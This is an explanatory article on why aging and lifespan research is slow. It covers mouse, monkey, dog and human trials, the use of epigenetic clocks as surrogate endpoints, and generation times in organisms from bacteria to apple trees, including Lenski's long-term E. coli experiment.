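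The calculation is very different for a drug that relieves hay fever, because delaying it causes no deaths. Even a small chance of a late cancer could justify waiting. Patients would have lost nothing by waiting for DES, because it didn't work. The ICH numbers partly reflect this difference, since they apply only to conditions that aren't life-threatening and allow for more data when the benefit is small.

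Skysona is a harder case. Untreated, the disease it treats usually kills boys within a few years of the first symptoms. CGTLive reports that 81 percent of trial patients were alive after four years without major disability, blood cancer or a donor transplant. Waiting ten years to learn the full cancer risk would have denied the treatment to boys who fell ill in the meantime. But some boys developed cancer before Skysona had time to help them, and a transplant from a well-matched donor is an alternative for those who can get one. In 2025 the FDA kept Skysona on the market but restricted it to boys without such a donor.

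## Why do lifespan studies take so long?

A lifespan study takes about as long as its subjects live, which is a month or so for worms, three to four years for mice and decades for monkeys. At recent American death rates, following 50-year-old men until nine in ten had died would take about 46 years. Researchers can get an answer sooner, though to a somewhat different question, by studying a species that ages faster, starting with old participants, or counting diseases as well as deaths.

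### How fast does the risk of death rise with age?

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates rise exponentially:

death rate = α × e^(β × age)

*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this *Gompertz law* to American men in 2010–2019, with an α of 0.000058 and a β of 0.085 per year. The death rate doubles about every eight years (ln 2 ÷ β), so 80-year-olds die at about 13 times the rate of 50-year-olds.

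Choosing older participants therefore greatly shortens the time it takes for enough deaths to accumulate. Suppose 5,000 men join a trial on the same day, and half of them take a drug that immediately cuts their death rate by 25 percent. Detecting that effect takes 508 deaths, according to the formula for event-driven trials.

| Age at start | Deaths per 1,000 men a year without the drug | Wait for 508 deaths | Average life added if treatment continues |
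|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 15 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 | 10 | 9 years | 2.7 years |
| 70 | 22 | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 80 | 52 | 2.1 years | 1.8 years |

The youngest group takes seven times as long as the oldest, rather than 13 times, because the younger men grow older during the trial.

The drug adds at most 3.3 years to the average life, and less when treatment starts late. The death rate doubles with every eight years of age, so it rises by a third in 3.3 years. A lasting 25 percent cut cancels that rise, giving people the death rate of someone 3.3 years younger. To add eight years, a drug would have to halve the death rate at every age.

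A drug might instead slow aging itself, so that the death rate climbs more gradually. If it made β a fifth smaller from age 50, men would live almost five years longer on average. But treated and untreated men would start with the same death rate, and it would take 17 years for the treated men's rate to fall 25 percent below that of the untreated men. In a trial of 80-year-olds, the death rates would differ by only about 3 percent after two years. A short trial in old people could easily miss a drug like this, even though it would help a 50-year-old more than the first drug would.

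The Gompertz law is an approximation. After about age 80, recorded death rates rise more slowly than the law predicts, though *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes at least some of the slowdown to bad records. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, notes that researchers have found other mortality patterns in some species.

### What have the mouse studies found?

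Much of the best evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging (NIA) funds. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes its design. Each year the programme asks for suggestions of drugs to test. Three laboratories then run the same experiment on genetically varied mice of both sexes, using enough mice for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in lifespan even if one laboratory produces no data. Such an experiment takes three to four years from the birth of the mice and can cost $100,000 to $300,000.

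Using three laboratories avoids a separate replication, which would take another three to four years, but it doesn't make the first result arrive any sooner.

Rapamycin, an immunosuppressant used after organ transplants, has extended lifespan in mice more than any other single drug, raising the median by 23 percent in males and 26 percent in females. The first experiment began in 2006 and its results appeared in 2009, according to *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases*. Some of the mice started the drug at about 9 months and others at about 20 months, which is past middle age. *Longevity, aging and rapamycin* reports no obvious difference between the two groups' gains, although researchers had generally believed that treatment so late in life would do little.

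A similar effect in people would add about 20 years to a life of 80. A drug would have to cut death rates at every age by about 82 percent to do that, according to the Gompertz law. If it did so immediately, researchers could detect the effect after roughly 14 deaths, which would take about half a year in a trial of 1,000 80-year-olds. Human trials of aging drugs have to be long partly because researchers expect much weaker effects. Austad and colleagues say no drug is known to slow aging in humans.

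Starting treatment late saves calendar time only if old animals are already available. A laboratory that first has to raise its mice to 20 months of age still waits three to four years in total. This is less of a problem in human trials, because millions of people are already 70.

But a late start can change the result. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, had no significant effect on the lifespan of female mice that took it throughout adulthood. When females started it at 16 months, they died sooner, while males lived longer. Old females had about three times as much of the drug in their blood as old males, so it may have been toxic to them. Results from a trial that enrolls only old people may be wrong for someone who would start treatment at 40.

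Mice may also live longer for reasons that have little to do with aging. About 80 percent of the programme's mice die of cancer, so a drug could extend their lives just by preventing tumours. Rapamycin seems to do more than that: in mice examined at 22 months, it had reduced nine of ten kinds of age-related tissue change, although only five of the reductions were statistically significant.

Most drugs in the programme fail to extend life, and about 15 percent work at the first dose tested. Fourteen drugs or combinations have extended life, nine of them only in males. More money can help, because laboratories can test many drugs in parallel. Testing seven drugs at a 15 percent success rate gives about a two-in-three chance of at least one success within the same four years. Finding the right dose is harder to speed up, because each attempt adds three to four years if researchers wait for one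 result before choosing the next dose.

### Would worms be faster?

The worm *C. elegans* ages about 50 times faster than a mouse, so researchers can measure its lifespan in about a month. One proposed project would test a million drugs and drug combinations on worms in a few years for less than $5 million, which nobody could do with mice.

Tests in worms can't identify every drug that works in mammals. Acarbose, another diabetes drug, extends the lives of mice by changing how they digest food, a process with no clear equivalent in worms. Rapamycin works in both species, but its effect varies even among worms. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* describes one experiment in which rapamycin increased lifespan by 9 percent and another, in a different strain, in which it increased maximum lifespan by 29 percent.

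Austad and colleagues say there isn't enough data to estimate how often a drug that extends life in worms will do the same in mice. If worm tests raised the mouse success rate from 15 to 30 percent, laboratories would need half as many mouse experiments for each success, but each experiment would still take three to four years.

### Why did two monkey studies disagree for decades?

*Calorie restriction*, eating much less than usual without becoming malnourished, extends life in most strains of laboratory mice and rats. Two American groups began testing it in rhesus monkeys, which live for a median of about 26 years in captivity and sometimes reach 40. The National Institute on Aging started in 1987 with 121 monkeys, and the University of Wisconsin started in 1989 with 76. The restricted monkeys were supposed to eat about 30 percent less than the controls.

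In the Wisconsin study, control monkeys died at almost twice the rate of calorie-restricted ones, but the NIA study found no significant difference in survival. More than 20 years into both studies, *Will calorie restriction work in humans?* (Cava and Fontana, 2013) could still only suggest that diet and study design might explain the conflict. Four years later, the two teams published a joint comparison of their data in *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017).

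They think much of the disagreement came from the control groups. Wisconsin's controls could eat as much as they wanted during the day, and sucrose made up 45 percent of their carbohydrates. These monkeys weighed about 18 percent more than typical captive monkeys. The NIA gave its controls measured portions of a diet with less fat and much less sugar, and many of them were lean. The NIA therefore seems to have compared moderate eating with even lighter eating, which offered little further benefit.

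Unlike Wisconsin, the NIA put some monkeys on the diet as juveniles, and restriction at that age doesn't seem to help monkeys live longer. Endometriosis, a disease of the womb lining, killed 12 of the 44 females that the NIA had enrolled as juveniles or adults, compared with 2 of 30 in Wisconsin. These deaths made it harder to see any effect of diet.

Chance may also have contributed. Researchers would need about 108 deaths for a 90 percent probability of detecting an effect as large as Wisconsin's, and that study had only 76 monkeys. Neither research team had made longevity its main outcome.

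The studies agreed much better on disease. Age-related conditions such as arthritis, diabetes and cancer appeared at 2.7 times the rate in Wisconsin's controls as in its restricted monkeys. Among the NIA monkeys that entered the study before old age, the rate was about twice as high in controls. Animals usually develop these conditions before they die, so counting them can give an answer sooner than counting deaths. In July 2015, 28 years after the NIA study began, 38 percent of those NIA monkeys were still alive.

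Design mistakes in lifespan studies take years to correct. A mouse laboratory that chooses a poor control diet can correct it and have a new result in four years. If researchers restarted the monkey studies now with a better diet, they might have to wait until the 2050s. CALERIE, a trial of calorie restriction in people, lasted only two years and couldn't measure survival. Researchers are studying rapamycin in marmosets, small monkeys with shorter lives, and Austad and colleagues expect data within a few years.

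### Can dogs give an answer sooner?

A common rule of thumb is that dogs age seven times as fast as people. They get many of the same diseases as people, live in the same homes and often receive good medical care, so they may be a better guide to human aging than laboratory mice.

The Dog Aging Project, an American research programme, is testing rapamycin in a trial called TRIAD. Dogs must be at least seven years old and weigh 44 to 120 pounds. Owners give them rapamycin or a placebo once a week for the first year. Vets examine each dog seven times over three years, according to the project's *Inside TRIAD*. By the rule of thumb that one dog year equals seven human years, that covers about two decades of human aging. The trial is designed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent change in lifespan.

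In TRIAD, the Dog Aging Project's trial of rapamycin in dogs, recruitment has taken longer than the follow-up. The Colorado Veterinary Medical Association's *Can Rapamycin Slow Aging in Dogs?* gives a target of 580 dogs. Urban Dog NYC's *Dogs Wanted for The Dog Aging Project's TRIAD Program* reports that enrollment began in 2021 and that the researchers hoped to finish it by the end of 2026 and the whole trial by 2029.

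The researchers have added hospitals since the trial began and received a grant from the National Institutes of Health in 2024. The first dogs have completed their three years, but the trial has not yet produced a lifespan result. Even on the hoped-for schedule, the trial would take eight years, with five of them spent mostly on finding dogs.

Loyal, a company in San Francisco, may be able to sell a lifespan drug for dogs before it has proved that the drug extends life. Its main candidate, LOY-002, is a daily tablet for dogs aged 10 and older that weigh at least 14 pounds. The FDA can grant *conditional approval* to some animal drugs that need long or complex studies. The company has to show that the drug is safe, that it can manufacture the drug properly, and that it has a reasonable expectation that the drug works. It can then sell the drug while it gathers proof of effectiveness, as with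 accelerated approval for human drugs.

The FDA accepted LOY-002's evidence on expected effectiveness in February 2025. Loyal (2026) announced in January that the agency had also accepted the safety evidence. The manufacturing section was still in progress in mid-2026, according to Sidewalk Dog, a website for dog owners.

The proof is supposed to come from STAY, a placebo-controlled study in which Loyal is following 1,300 dogs at 70 clinics. Veterinary Practice News' *Canine longevity drug advances toward FDA approval* says that STAY began in December 2023 and should take about four years, so it would end around December 2027. It also says that Loyal expected conditional approval by late 2025. That would have put the drug on sale about two years before the study ended. By mid-2026 the possible gap had shrunk to a year and a half, for reasons unrelated to how fast the dogs age.

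Loyal also spent a long time working out what evidence the FDA would accept. It says the effectiveness section for LOY-001, an earlier drug for large breeds, is over 2,300 pages long and took more than four years to produce because no lifespan drug had been through the process before. That is about as long as STAY should take. Later drugs can presumably get through the process faster. But until STAY's results are in, owners who buy LOY-002 won't know whether it makes dogs live longer.

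### Why hasn't the main human trial started?

Researchers have been planning a trial called Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) for more than a decade. Metformin is a safe, very cheap diabetes drug that doctors have used for over 60 years. The American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), a charity, manages the project. AFAR's *The TAME Trial* describes a plan to enroll more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 sites in a set of six-year trials.

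TAME has a *composite endpoint*, which counts whichever of several outcomes happens to a participant first, so the researchers would not have to wait for everyone to die. *Recommendations for biomarker data collection in clinical trials by longevity biotechnology companies* lists the outcomes as a heart attack, coronary heart disease, most cancers, cognitive impairment or dementia, and death.

Suppose 2 percent of participants die each year and another 4 percent develop one of the diseases first. With 3,000 people, 508 deaths would take about nine years to accumulate, while 508 composite events would take about three.

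But the result would be harder to interpret. If heart disease accounts for half of the events and a drug prevents half of those, the total falls by 25 percent, even if the drug does nothing for cancer or dementia. That drug would be valuable, but it wouldn't have slowed aging. *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics* notes that death rates from most diseases rise exponentially over a wide range of ages, so a drug that slowed aging should delay several of them together.

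The researchers could look at each outcome separately, but they would have much less data for each. If the 508 events were spread evenly over five outcomes, the trial would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent reduction in a given outcome. They could fix this by enrolling more people, but the trial would cost more.

TAME, a proposed trial of metformin to slow aging, has not started because nobody has paid for it. The researchers met the FDA in 2015, and the agency agreed that a composite endpoint would be acceptable. Fight Aging!'s *Discussing the State of the TAME Clinical Trial, Metformin to Slow Aging* (2022) puts the cost at $30 million to $50 million, of which the NIH offered about $9 million for work on biomarkers. Metformin has no patent protection and costs about six cents a dose, so no company would earn much from a positive result. According to Genetic Literacy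 Project, Nir Barzilai, who leads the effort, once joked that he had predicted for seven years running that the trial would start "this year".

In August 2026 AFAR was still looking for donors. By then the trial had been delayed for eleven years, nearly twice as long as it was meant to run. Its cost isn't unusual for a large trial. Companies have spent ten times as much on fracture trials for osteoporosis drugs, which they could expect to sell under patent.

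The case for metformin has also weakened during the wait. Some laboratories reported that it extends the lives of mice, but the Interventions Testing Program could not reproduce this. Between 1996 and 1999, the Diabetes Prevention Program randomised 3,234 American adults at high risk of diabetes to metformin, a placebo or a programme of diet and exercise. *Effect of Lifestyle or Metformin on Claims-Based Multimorbidity* (Salive, Ames and colleagues, 2025) used insurance records to count chronic diseases in 1,173 of them up to 2020. The metformin group was as likely as the placebo group to have at least two of 15 conditions, while the diet and exercise group had 36 percent lower odds.

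This doesn't rule out a benefit. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* explains that the researchers offered everyone a lifestyle programme after the first phase, which would have made the groups more alike. Also, 85 percent of the people in the analysis had at least two conditions by the end. When almost everyone reaches an endpoint, researchers learn more from when people reached it than from whether they did, and TAME would measure that timing.

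Austad and colleagues suggest that researchers choosing a drug today might pick canagliflozin or a similar drug over metformin. They also point out that human trials of this kind are too expensive to test several drugs or doses side by side. If TAME tested metformin and found no benefit, a trial of the next drug would take another six years, plus the time needed to raise the money.

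## Can biomarkers of aging stand in for lifespan?

Biomarkers of aging cannot yet stand in for lifespan. The best ones predict which people will die sooner, and treatments can change some of these biomarkers within a year or two. But nobody has shown that people live longer when a treatment slows one. By the estimate below, a trial that measured a valid biomarker might take two years to show that a drug slows aging by a fifth, while a mortality trial of 3,000 people would take about 17.

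### How is an epigenetic clock built?

The most studied of these biomarkers are *epigenetic clocks*, formulas that estimate age, mortality risk or pace of aging from methyl groups attached to DNA. These chemical marks help control which genes a cell uses, and their pattern changes with age. A laboratory usually takes DNA from a blood sample and measures the share of DNA copies that carry the mark at each of several hundred thousand sites.

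Researchers then fit a regression that turns these shares into one number:

clock value = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …

Each m is the share of marked copies at one site, from 0 to 1, and each b is the weight the regression gives that site. Because there are far more sites than people, an ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly by chance and then predict poorly for new people. Researchers therefore use a version that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero.

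What a clock measures depends on what researchers trained it to predict. *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes three generations of clocks, and the table gives an example of each.

| Clock | Trained to predict | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Horvath | Age in years | Samples from people of different ages, covering more than 50 types of tissue and cell |
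| GrimAge | Risk of death | Blood proteins, smoking history and deaths among more than 2,300 people in the Framingham Heart Study |
| DunedinPACE | Pace of decline | 19 measures of health in 817 people of the same age, examined at 26, 32, 38 and 45 |

A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless in a drug trial, because its reading would be the same whether or not the drug worked. GrimAge avoids this problem by estimating protein levels and past smoking from the marks and combining them into a risk of death. PhenoAge, another clock trained on mortality, does something similar with blood chemistry. DunedinPACE estimates the speed of aging instead of an age. A value of 1 means one year of biological aging per calendar year, and 0.9 means aging 10 percent more slowly. It took two decades of examinations to build but now requires only a single blood sample.

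To replace death as the endpoint of a trial, an aging clock has to predict death, respond to treatment, and respond in a way that reflects how much longer the treated people will live. The evidence is strongest for the first requirement, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

### Do the clocks predict death?

Most epigenetic clocks predict death, although the ones trained on age predict it only weakly. *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* (Kuo, Moore and colleagues, 2026) followed 699 people in two Italian towns for up to 24 years, during which 396 died. Among people of the same age and sex, those whose first GrimAge reading was one standard deviation higher had a 38 percent higher death rate. The same difference in reading went with a 23 percent higher death rate for DunedinPACE and 22 percent for PhenoAge. For two clocks trained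 on age, the death rate was 12 percent higher for Hannum and 6 percent higher for Horvath, and the Horvath difference could easily be chance. In a German study, *Comparing fourteen consensus biomarkers of aging*, the epigenetic pace of aging predicted death better than any of the other biomarkers.

A trial would rely on changes in a clock, and the evidence that these changes predict death is less clear. Kuo and colleagues had two or three samples from each person, taken years apart. On their own, changes in GrimAge and DunedinPACE barely predicted who would die. Changes in most clocks did predict death once the researchers adjusted for the first reading. The adjustment is reasonable because someone whose first reading is too high by chance will tend to appear to age more slowly afterwards.

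But nobody treated these people to slow their aging. A person's clock may speed up because they are becoming ill. In that case the change would predict death, but a drug that slowed the clock wouldn't necessarily prevent the illness.

### What did two years of calorie restriction do?

CALERIE, the human trial of calorie restriction, was the first randomised test of these clocks on a treatment that slows aging in animals. Researchers assigned 220 healthy adults aged 21 to 50, none of them obese, either to eat 25 percent fewer calories for two years or to eat as usual. The 145 people in the diet group cut their intake by about 12 percent on average. Waziry and colleagues later measured the DNA marks in stored blood from 197 participants.

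DunedinPACE fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the control group, which corresponds to aging 2 to 3 percent more slowly. The effect appeared by 12 months and remained at 24. It was larger in people who had cut their calories by more than 10 percent, as expected if the diet caused it. GrimAge and PhenoAge advanced equally fast in both groups.

Waziry and colleagues suggest that a slowing of 2 to 3 percent corresponds to a risk of death as much as 10 to 15 percent lower. This figure comes from studies of untreated people who aged at different speeds, and it probably assumes far more than two years of slower aging. According to the Gompertz law, two years at that pace would leave someone two to three weeks younger than otherwise and lower their death rate by about 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Fifty years at that pace would leave them 1 to 1.5 years younger and lower the death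 rate by 8 to 12 percent. The trial didn't follow people after the diet ended, so nobody knows whether the slowing lasted.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the measure. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* describes an earlier analysis of CALERIE that estimated biological age from ordinary clinical measurements. In that analysis, the control group aged 0.71 years per calendar year and the diet group aged 0.11, which is about 85 percent slower. By other measures, the same diet slowed aging by 2 to 3 percent or not at all.

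Weight loss may explain part of the effect. The 19 measures behind DunedinPACE include body mass index, waist-to-hip ratio, cholesterol and blood pressure, and losing weight improves most of them. *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans, CALERIETM Trial Analysis* gives this explanation some support. The diet moved the marks away from the pattern seen in heavier people at sites linked to body weight, but towards the pattern seen in older people at sites linked to age.

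### Why do the clocks disagree?

COSMOS, a large supplement trial, produced almost the opposite pattern to CALERIE. *Effects of daily multivitamin-multimineral and cocoa extract supplementation on epigenetic aging clocks* (2026) covers 958 of the trial's older participants, who took a multivitamin, cocoa extract, both or neither for two years.

| Treatment | DunedinPACE | GrimAge | PhenoAge |
|---|---|---|---|
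| Calorie restriction | 2–3% slower | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Multivitamin | No clear effect | 0.11 years less per year | 0.21 years less per year |
| Cocoa extract | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Dieting slows aging as measured by DunedinPACE but not by GrimAge, and the reverse is true of multivitamins. The clocks may be picking up different parts of aging, since DunedinPACE estimates its current speed and GrimAge estimates accumulated risk. But a company that measured both could report whichever one improved.

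The results on health don't settle which clock is right. *Effects of cocoa extract supplementation on physical performance measures* reports that neither supplement reduced deaths from all causes in the full COSMOS trial, though cocoa reduced cardiovascular deaths by 27 percent. None of the clocks responded to cocoa, which is some evidence against them. The multivitamin's lack of effect on total deaths doesn't count against GrimAge, because the predicted benefit was too small for the trial to detect. Two years of multivitamins made people about 0.23 GrimAge years younger. If a GrimAge year equals a year of real aging, that would lower the death rate by 2 percent, and a trial would need more than 100,000 deaths to detect it.

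Epigenetic clocks are also noisy. Retesting the same person can change a reading by 0.9 to 2.4 years, according to *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). Newer clocks combine many sites that tend to change together, so errors at single sites partly cancel out and repeat tests typically differ by 0.3 to 0.8 years. A drug that slowed aging by a fifth would change a reading by only 0.2 years after one year, so one customer can't tell from a before-and-after test whether a treatment worked. A large enough trial can average out the noise.

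*A Multidomain Lifestyle Intervention Is Associated With Improved Functional Trajectories* reports aging-clock results for 24 frail older adults. Over six months, the 16 who followed a lifestyle programme became 0.9 years younger on the PhenoAge clock, while the eight controls became 4.1 years older. The difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from the controls, who supposedly aged at eight times the normal speed.

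Borrus and colleagues re-examined three studies in which one clock had shown people getting younger. They calculated 11 more clocks for each study, and none changed significantly in the same direction. If 12 clocks were independent, a useless treatment would have about a 26 percent chance of significantly lowering at least one of them. Real clocks are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but still well above the 2.5 percent for a single clock.

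They recommend trusting a result more when less noisy versions of the clocks change, when clocks trained on mortality or the pace of aging change, and when several clocks change together. By these standards, CALERIE's result is fairly weak, because only one of its three main clocks changed.

### Can a treatment change the marks without changing aging?

A biomarker of aging can almost certainly change without a matching change in aging itself. Borrus and colleagues tested 30 patients, with an average age of 78, before and after major surgery. Within a day, the epigenetic clocks GrimAge, PhenoAge and DunedinPACE had all risen significantly. An earlier study they cite found that such increases can reverse. Borrus and colleagues treat the rise as a sign that the clocks work, since major surgery raises the risk of death. But it seems unlikely that people age in a day and then become younger again.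 The clocks were probably responding at least partly to inflammation, or to a change in which immune cells were in the blood.

*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 studies of treatments meant to promote longevity and calculated the same 16 epigenetic clocks for each. Across the clocks, 19 treatments lowered epigenetic age and five raised it. Anti-TNF drugs, which block an inflammatory signal, were among the most consistent at lowering it in patients with arthritis or bowel disease. Those patients may be aging more slowly, or the drugs may just be treating the inflammation that made their readings high. The same uncertainty matters for many other candidate drugs, because they also reduce inflammation.

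Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for the mix of blood cells to check whether changes in it explained the results, and most of the clocks that had responded still did. But they compared each person before and after treatment, not with a control group, so some patients might have improved without treatment. Some of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, which sells epigenetic tests.

Clocks can also miss real benefits. Stopping smoking is one of the best-established ways to live longer, yet it significantly lowered only one of the newer, less noisy clocks in this collection. The study may have been too small or too short to show an effect on more of them.

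A drug could even lower a clock's age estimate by doing harm. Some of the marks that accumulate with age may be part of the body's defence against damage, and removing them would make someone look younger on the clock but leave them worse off. Researchers have built separate clocks for harmful and protective changes, and Sehgal and colleagues found that most treatments lowered both.

The closest thing to evidence that slowing an aging clock improves health comes from DO-HEALTH, a trial of omega-3, vitamin D and exercise in 2,157 older people. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* reports that omega-3 slowed some clocks and that adding the other two treatments increased the effect, especially on PhenoAge. In the full trial, the combination had also reduced cancer and early signs of frailty. These results are encouraging, but they come from one trial, and the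 treatments could have affected the clocks and the diseases through separate mechanisms.

At a meeting in May, the FDA's chief scientist, Steven Kozlowski, said that no aging biomarker is a validated surrogate endpoint or even reasonably likely to predict a benefit (Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Affecting the Aging Trajectory*, 2026). A company therefore can't use one to get accelerated approval.

### How much time would a valid clock save?

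The hypothetical drug that slows aging by a fifth would make the death rate rise more gradually with age. After ten years, the treated group's death rate would be only 16 percent lower. The table shows how long researchers would have to wait for a 90 percent chance of detecting the drug's effect on deaths, using the Gompertz figures for American men and assuming everyone joins the trial at 70 on the same day.

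| Participants | Mortality trial | Time saved by a two-year clock trial |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 17 years | 15 years |
| 20,000 | 9.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 100,000 | 6 years | 4 years |

The clock trial would also be much smaller. Based on how precisely COSMOS measured GrimAge, a two-year trial would need about 560 people to detect a slowing of 0.2 years per year. GrimAge normally advances by only about 0.7 years per calendar year, so slowing it by a fifth would be a change of about 0.14 years per year, which would take about twice as many people to detect. At either size, researchers could test several drugs or doses at once.

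Deaths are a particularly slow endpoint for a drug like this because its benefit builds up gradually. If a drug cut the death rate by 25 percent from the first day, a trial of 5,000 70-year-olds would take 4.5 years, and a two-year clock trial would save only about 2.5 years. Another faster option is TAME's planned endpoint, which combines diseases and deaths. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* estimates that this would require following 3,000 people for five years, so the clock trial would save three years.

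At the May meeting, David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine argued for very large, shorter mortality trials. In his laboratory's rodent studies, counting deaths over a limited period in a large group gave similar results to waiting for most of the animals to die. Such a trial would not need a validated surrogate. The table suggests that a trial of 100,000 people would still take about six years if the drug slows aging gradually, but much less time if it lowers the death rate at once.

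A two-year trial based on an aging clock couldn't show whether the slowing lasts or detect late harms, which are serious gaps for a drug that healthy people might take for the rest of their lives.

### Why are old blood samples the fastest way to test a clock?

To validate a clock against deaths in new trials, researchers would have to run the trials it is supposed to replace. If 3,000 people started the example drug in January 2027, the answer would come in 2044. But some finished trials stored blood from before and during treatment, and researchers already know what happened to the participants. Because the lag time and the accumulation time have already passed, researchers can measure the DNA marks now and check whether the treatments that changed a clock most also improved health most.

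AFAR, the charity behind TAME, started a project called FAST in 2022 to do this. It looks for biomarkers that change within months. Belsky Lab's *Finding Aging Biomarkers by Searching Existing Trials (FAST)* lists six trials that have joined:

- the Diabetes Prevention Program
- PRESERVED-HF and DEFINE-HF, which tested dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug, in heart failure
- SELECT, which tested the weight-loss drug semaglutide in people with cardiovascular disease
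- VIBRANT, which tested whether rapamycin preserves the ovaries of healthy young women
- CALERIE

The Diabetes Prevention Program could be especially informative. Two decades later, people in its diet and exercise group were less likely to have several chronic diseases, while metformin made no clear difference, so a good clock should have slowed more with diet and exercise than with metformin. SELECT can test whether a clock tracks a reduction in heart attacks and strokes. CALERIE and VIBRANT can show only whether treatment changes a clock's reading, because their participants were too young and the trials too short for many deaths or diseases to occur.

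Six trials is a small number for testing a surrogate. An analysis of bone density as a surrogate used 22 trials to estimate how closely it tracked fractures, and the estimate for hip fractures was still very uncertain. Daniel Belsky, who leads FAST, is also an inventor of DunedinPACE, so it would help if other researchers repeated the comparison.

Stored samples don't eliminate administrative time. AFAR (2026) announced in March, four years after FAST began, that the project would continue with federal money. Researchers also still disagree about how to validate biomarkers of aging. The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium, an international group of researchers, has worked on standards for about three years, but one of its leaders acknowledged in December that there was no consensus (Moqri (2025), in *BIOMARKERS OF AGING*).

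FAST's new funding comes from PROSPR, a programme of the US health research agency ARPA-H. The agency plans to spend up to $144 million over five years on seven teams, and aims to test aging drugs in one to three years instead of decades. One team in San Antonio is planning a phase 3 trial of three approved drugs: rapamycin, semaglutide and an SGLT2 inhibitor, the class that includes canagliflozin. The programme should end around 2031 if it stays on schedule.

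PROSPR relies heavily on *intrinsic capacity*, a combined measure of movement, thinking, mood, senses and vitality. FDA staff at the May meeting said that measures of how people feel and function need much less validation than molecular biomarkers. Walking further or remembering more is a benefit in itself, whatever it does to lifespan. Using such measures would get drugs to patients sooner, but researchers still wouldn't know whether the drugs extend life.

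The XPRIZE Healthspan competition takes a similar approach, requiring teams to restore muscle, cognitive and immune function by at least ten years in people aged 50 to 90, with no more than a year of treatment. According to XPRIZE's *20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging*, the finalists will run trials between 2026 and 2029, and the organisers will award up to $81 million in 2030. Like an exercise programme, a winning treatment might make people stronger and sharper without slowing their aging.

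The competition will also store blood and cells from its trials. These samples could eventually help to validate a clock, but only if someone tracks the participants' health after the prize is awarded. *Recommendations for biomarker data collection in clinical trials by longevity biotechnology companies* advises every company in the field to store blood at regular intervals, record a wide range of health outcomes and get consent at the start for later research. This costs little compared with the trial itself. A company that doesn't store samples during a trial can't collect them afterward, so testing a clock on that drug would mean starting the wait for health outcomes again.

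## How far can growth and generation times be shortened?

Breeders have roughly halved the time between generations of dairy cattle and wheat, and can make apple and plum trees flower within about a year. Researchers can make lab-grown human nerve cells mature weeks early, but nobody has made a whole mammalian embryo develop normally at a faster pace. Researchers also still have to wait until children grow up to learn how much taller a growth drug has made them.

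### How many generations fit into a year?

Each generation has to grow up before it can produce the next, so generations run in sequence however many laboratories take part. The table gives typical figures.

| Organism | One generation | What a year of research allows |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria | 20 minutes at best | Thousands of generations, enough to watch evolution |
| *C. elegans* worms | 3 to 4 days | About 100 generations |
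| Fruit flies | 10 to 14 days | About 30 generations of selection |
| Mice | About 10 weeks | Five generations, enough to combine a few mutations |
| Spring wheat | 4 months or more | Two or three generations |
| Dairy cattle | 2 to 3 years | One pregnancy and a three-month-old calf |
| Apple trees | 5 years or more | A seedling that has not flowered |

The easiest way to save time is often to switch species, as aging researchers do when they use worms. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. Laboratories constantly use bacteria to copy DNA, which takes up to a week, and McCarty estimates that bacteria that grew twice as fast would save a day or two. But researchers who need to know how human cells behave can't switch species, and human cells divide about once a day.

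### A study that counts generations

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put *E. coli* into 12 flasks to see whether evolution would take the same course in each. Every day since, apart from some pauses, someone has moved 1 percent of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. That growth takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, or generations, a day. Lenski originally planned to run the experiment for 2,000 generations, which takes a little under a year (Fox and Lenski 2015, *From Here to Eternity*).

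*Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment restarted at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after moving from Texas back to Michigan. At 6.6 generations a day, 82,000 generations take 34 years, but the experiment had been going for 37.5. Moves and the pandemic account for much of the 3.5-year difference, so only about a tenth of the time was avoidable.

The bacteria could in principle go through 6.6 doublings in a few hours, so researchers could feed them more often. But that would be a different experiment, because the bacteria have adapted to a daily cycle of plenty and starvation. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that their ancestors took about an hour to start growing in a fresh flask, while the evolved bacteria start at once. With more flasks, researchers could measure more precisely how repeatable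 evolution is, but they would not reach generation 82,000 any sooner.

In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, the bacteria in one flask began to eat citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* describes evidence that this change required mutations in sequence, rather than just a rare accident that more flasks would probably have produced sooner. Bacteria that researchers built with just two mutations can make full use of citrate, but the population apparently couldn't evolve this way until it had acquired one or more earlier mutations. Lenski's colleague Zachary Blount tested this by reviving frozen samples from different years and letting them evolve again. Citrate users reappeared only in populations that he started from later samples.

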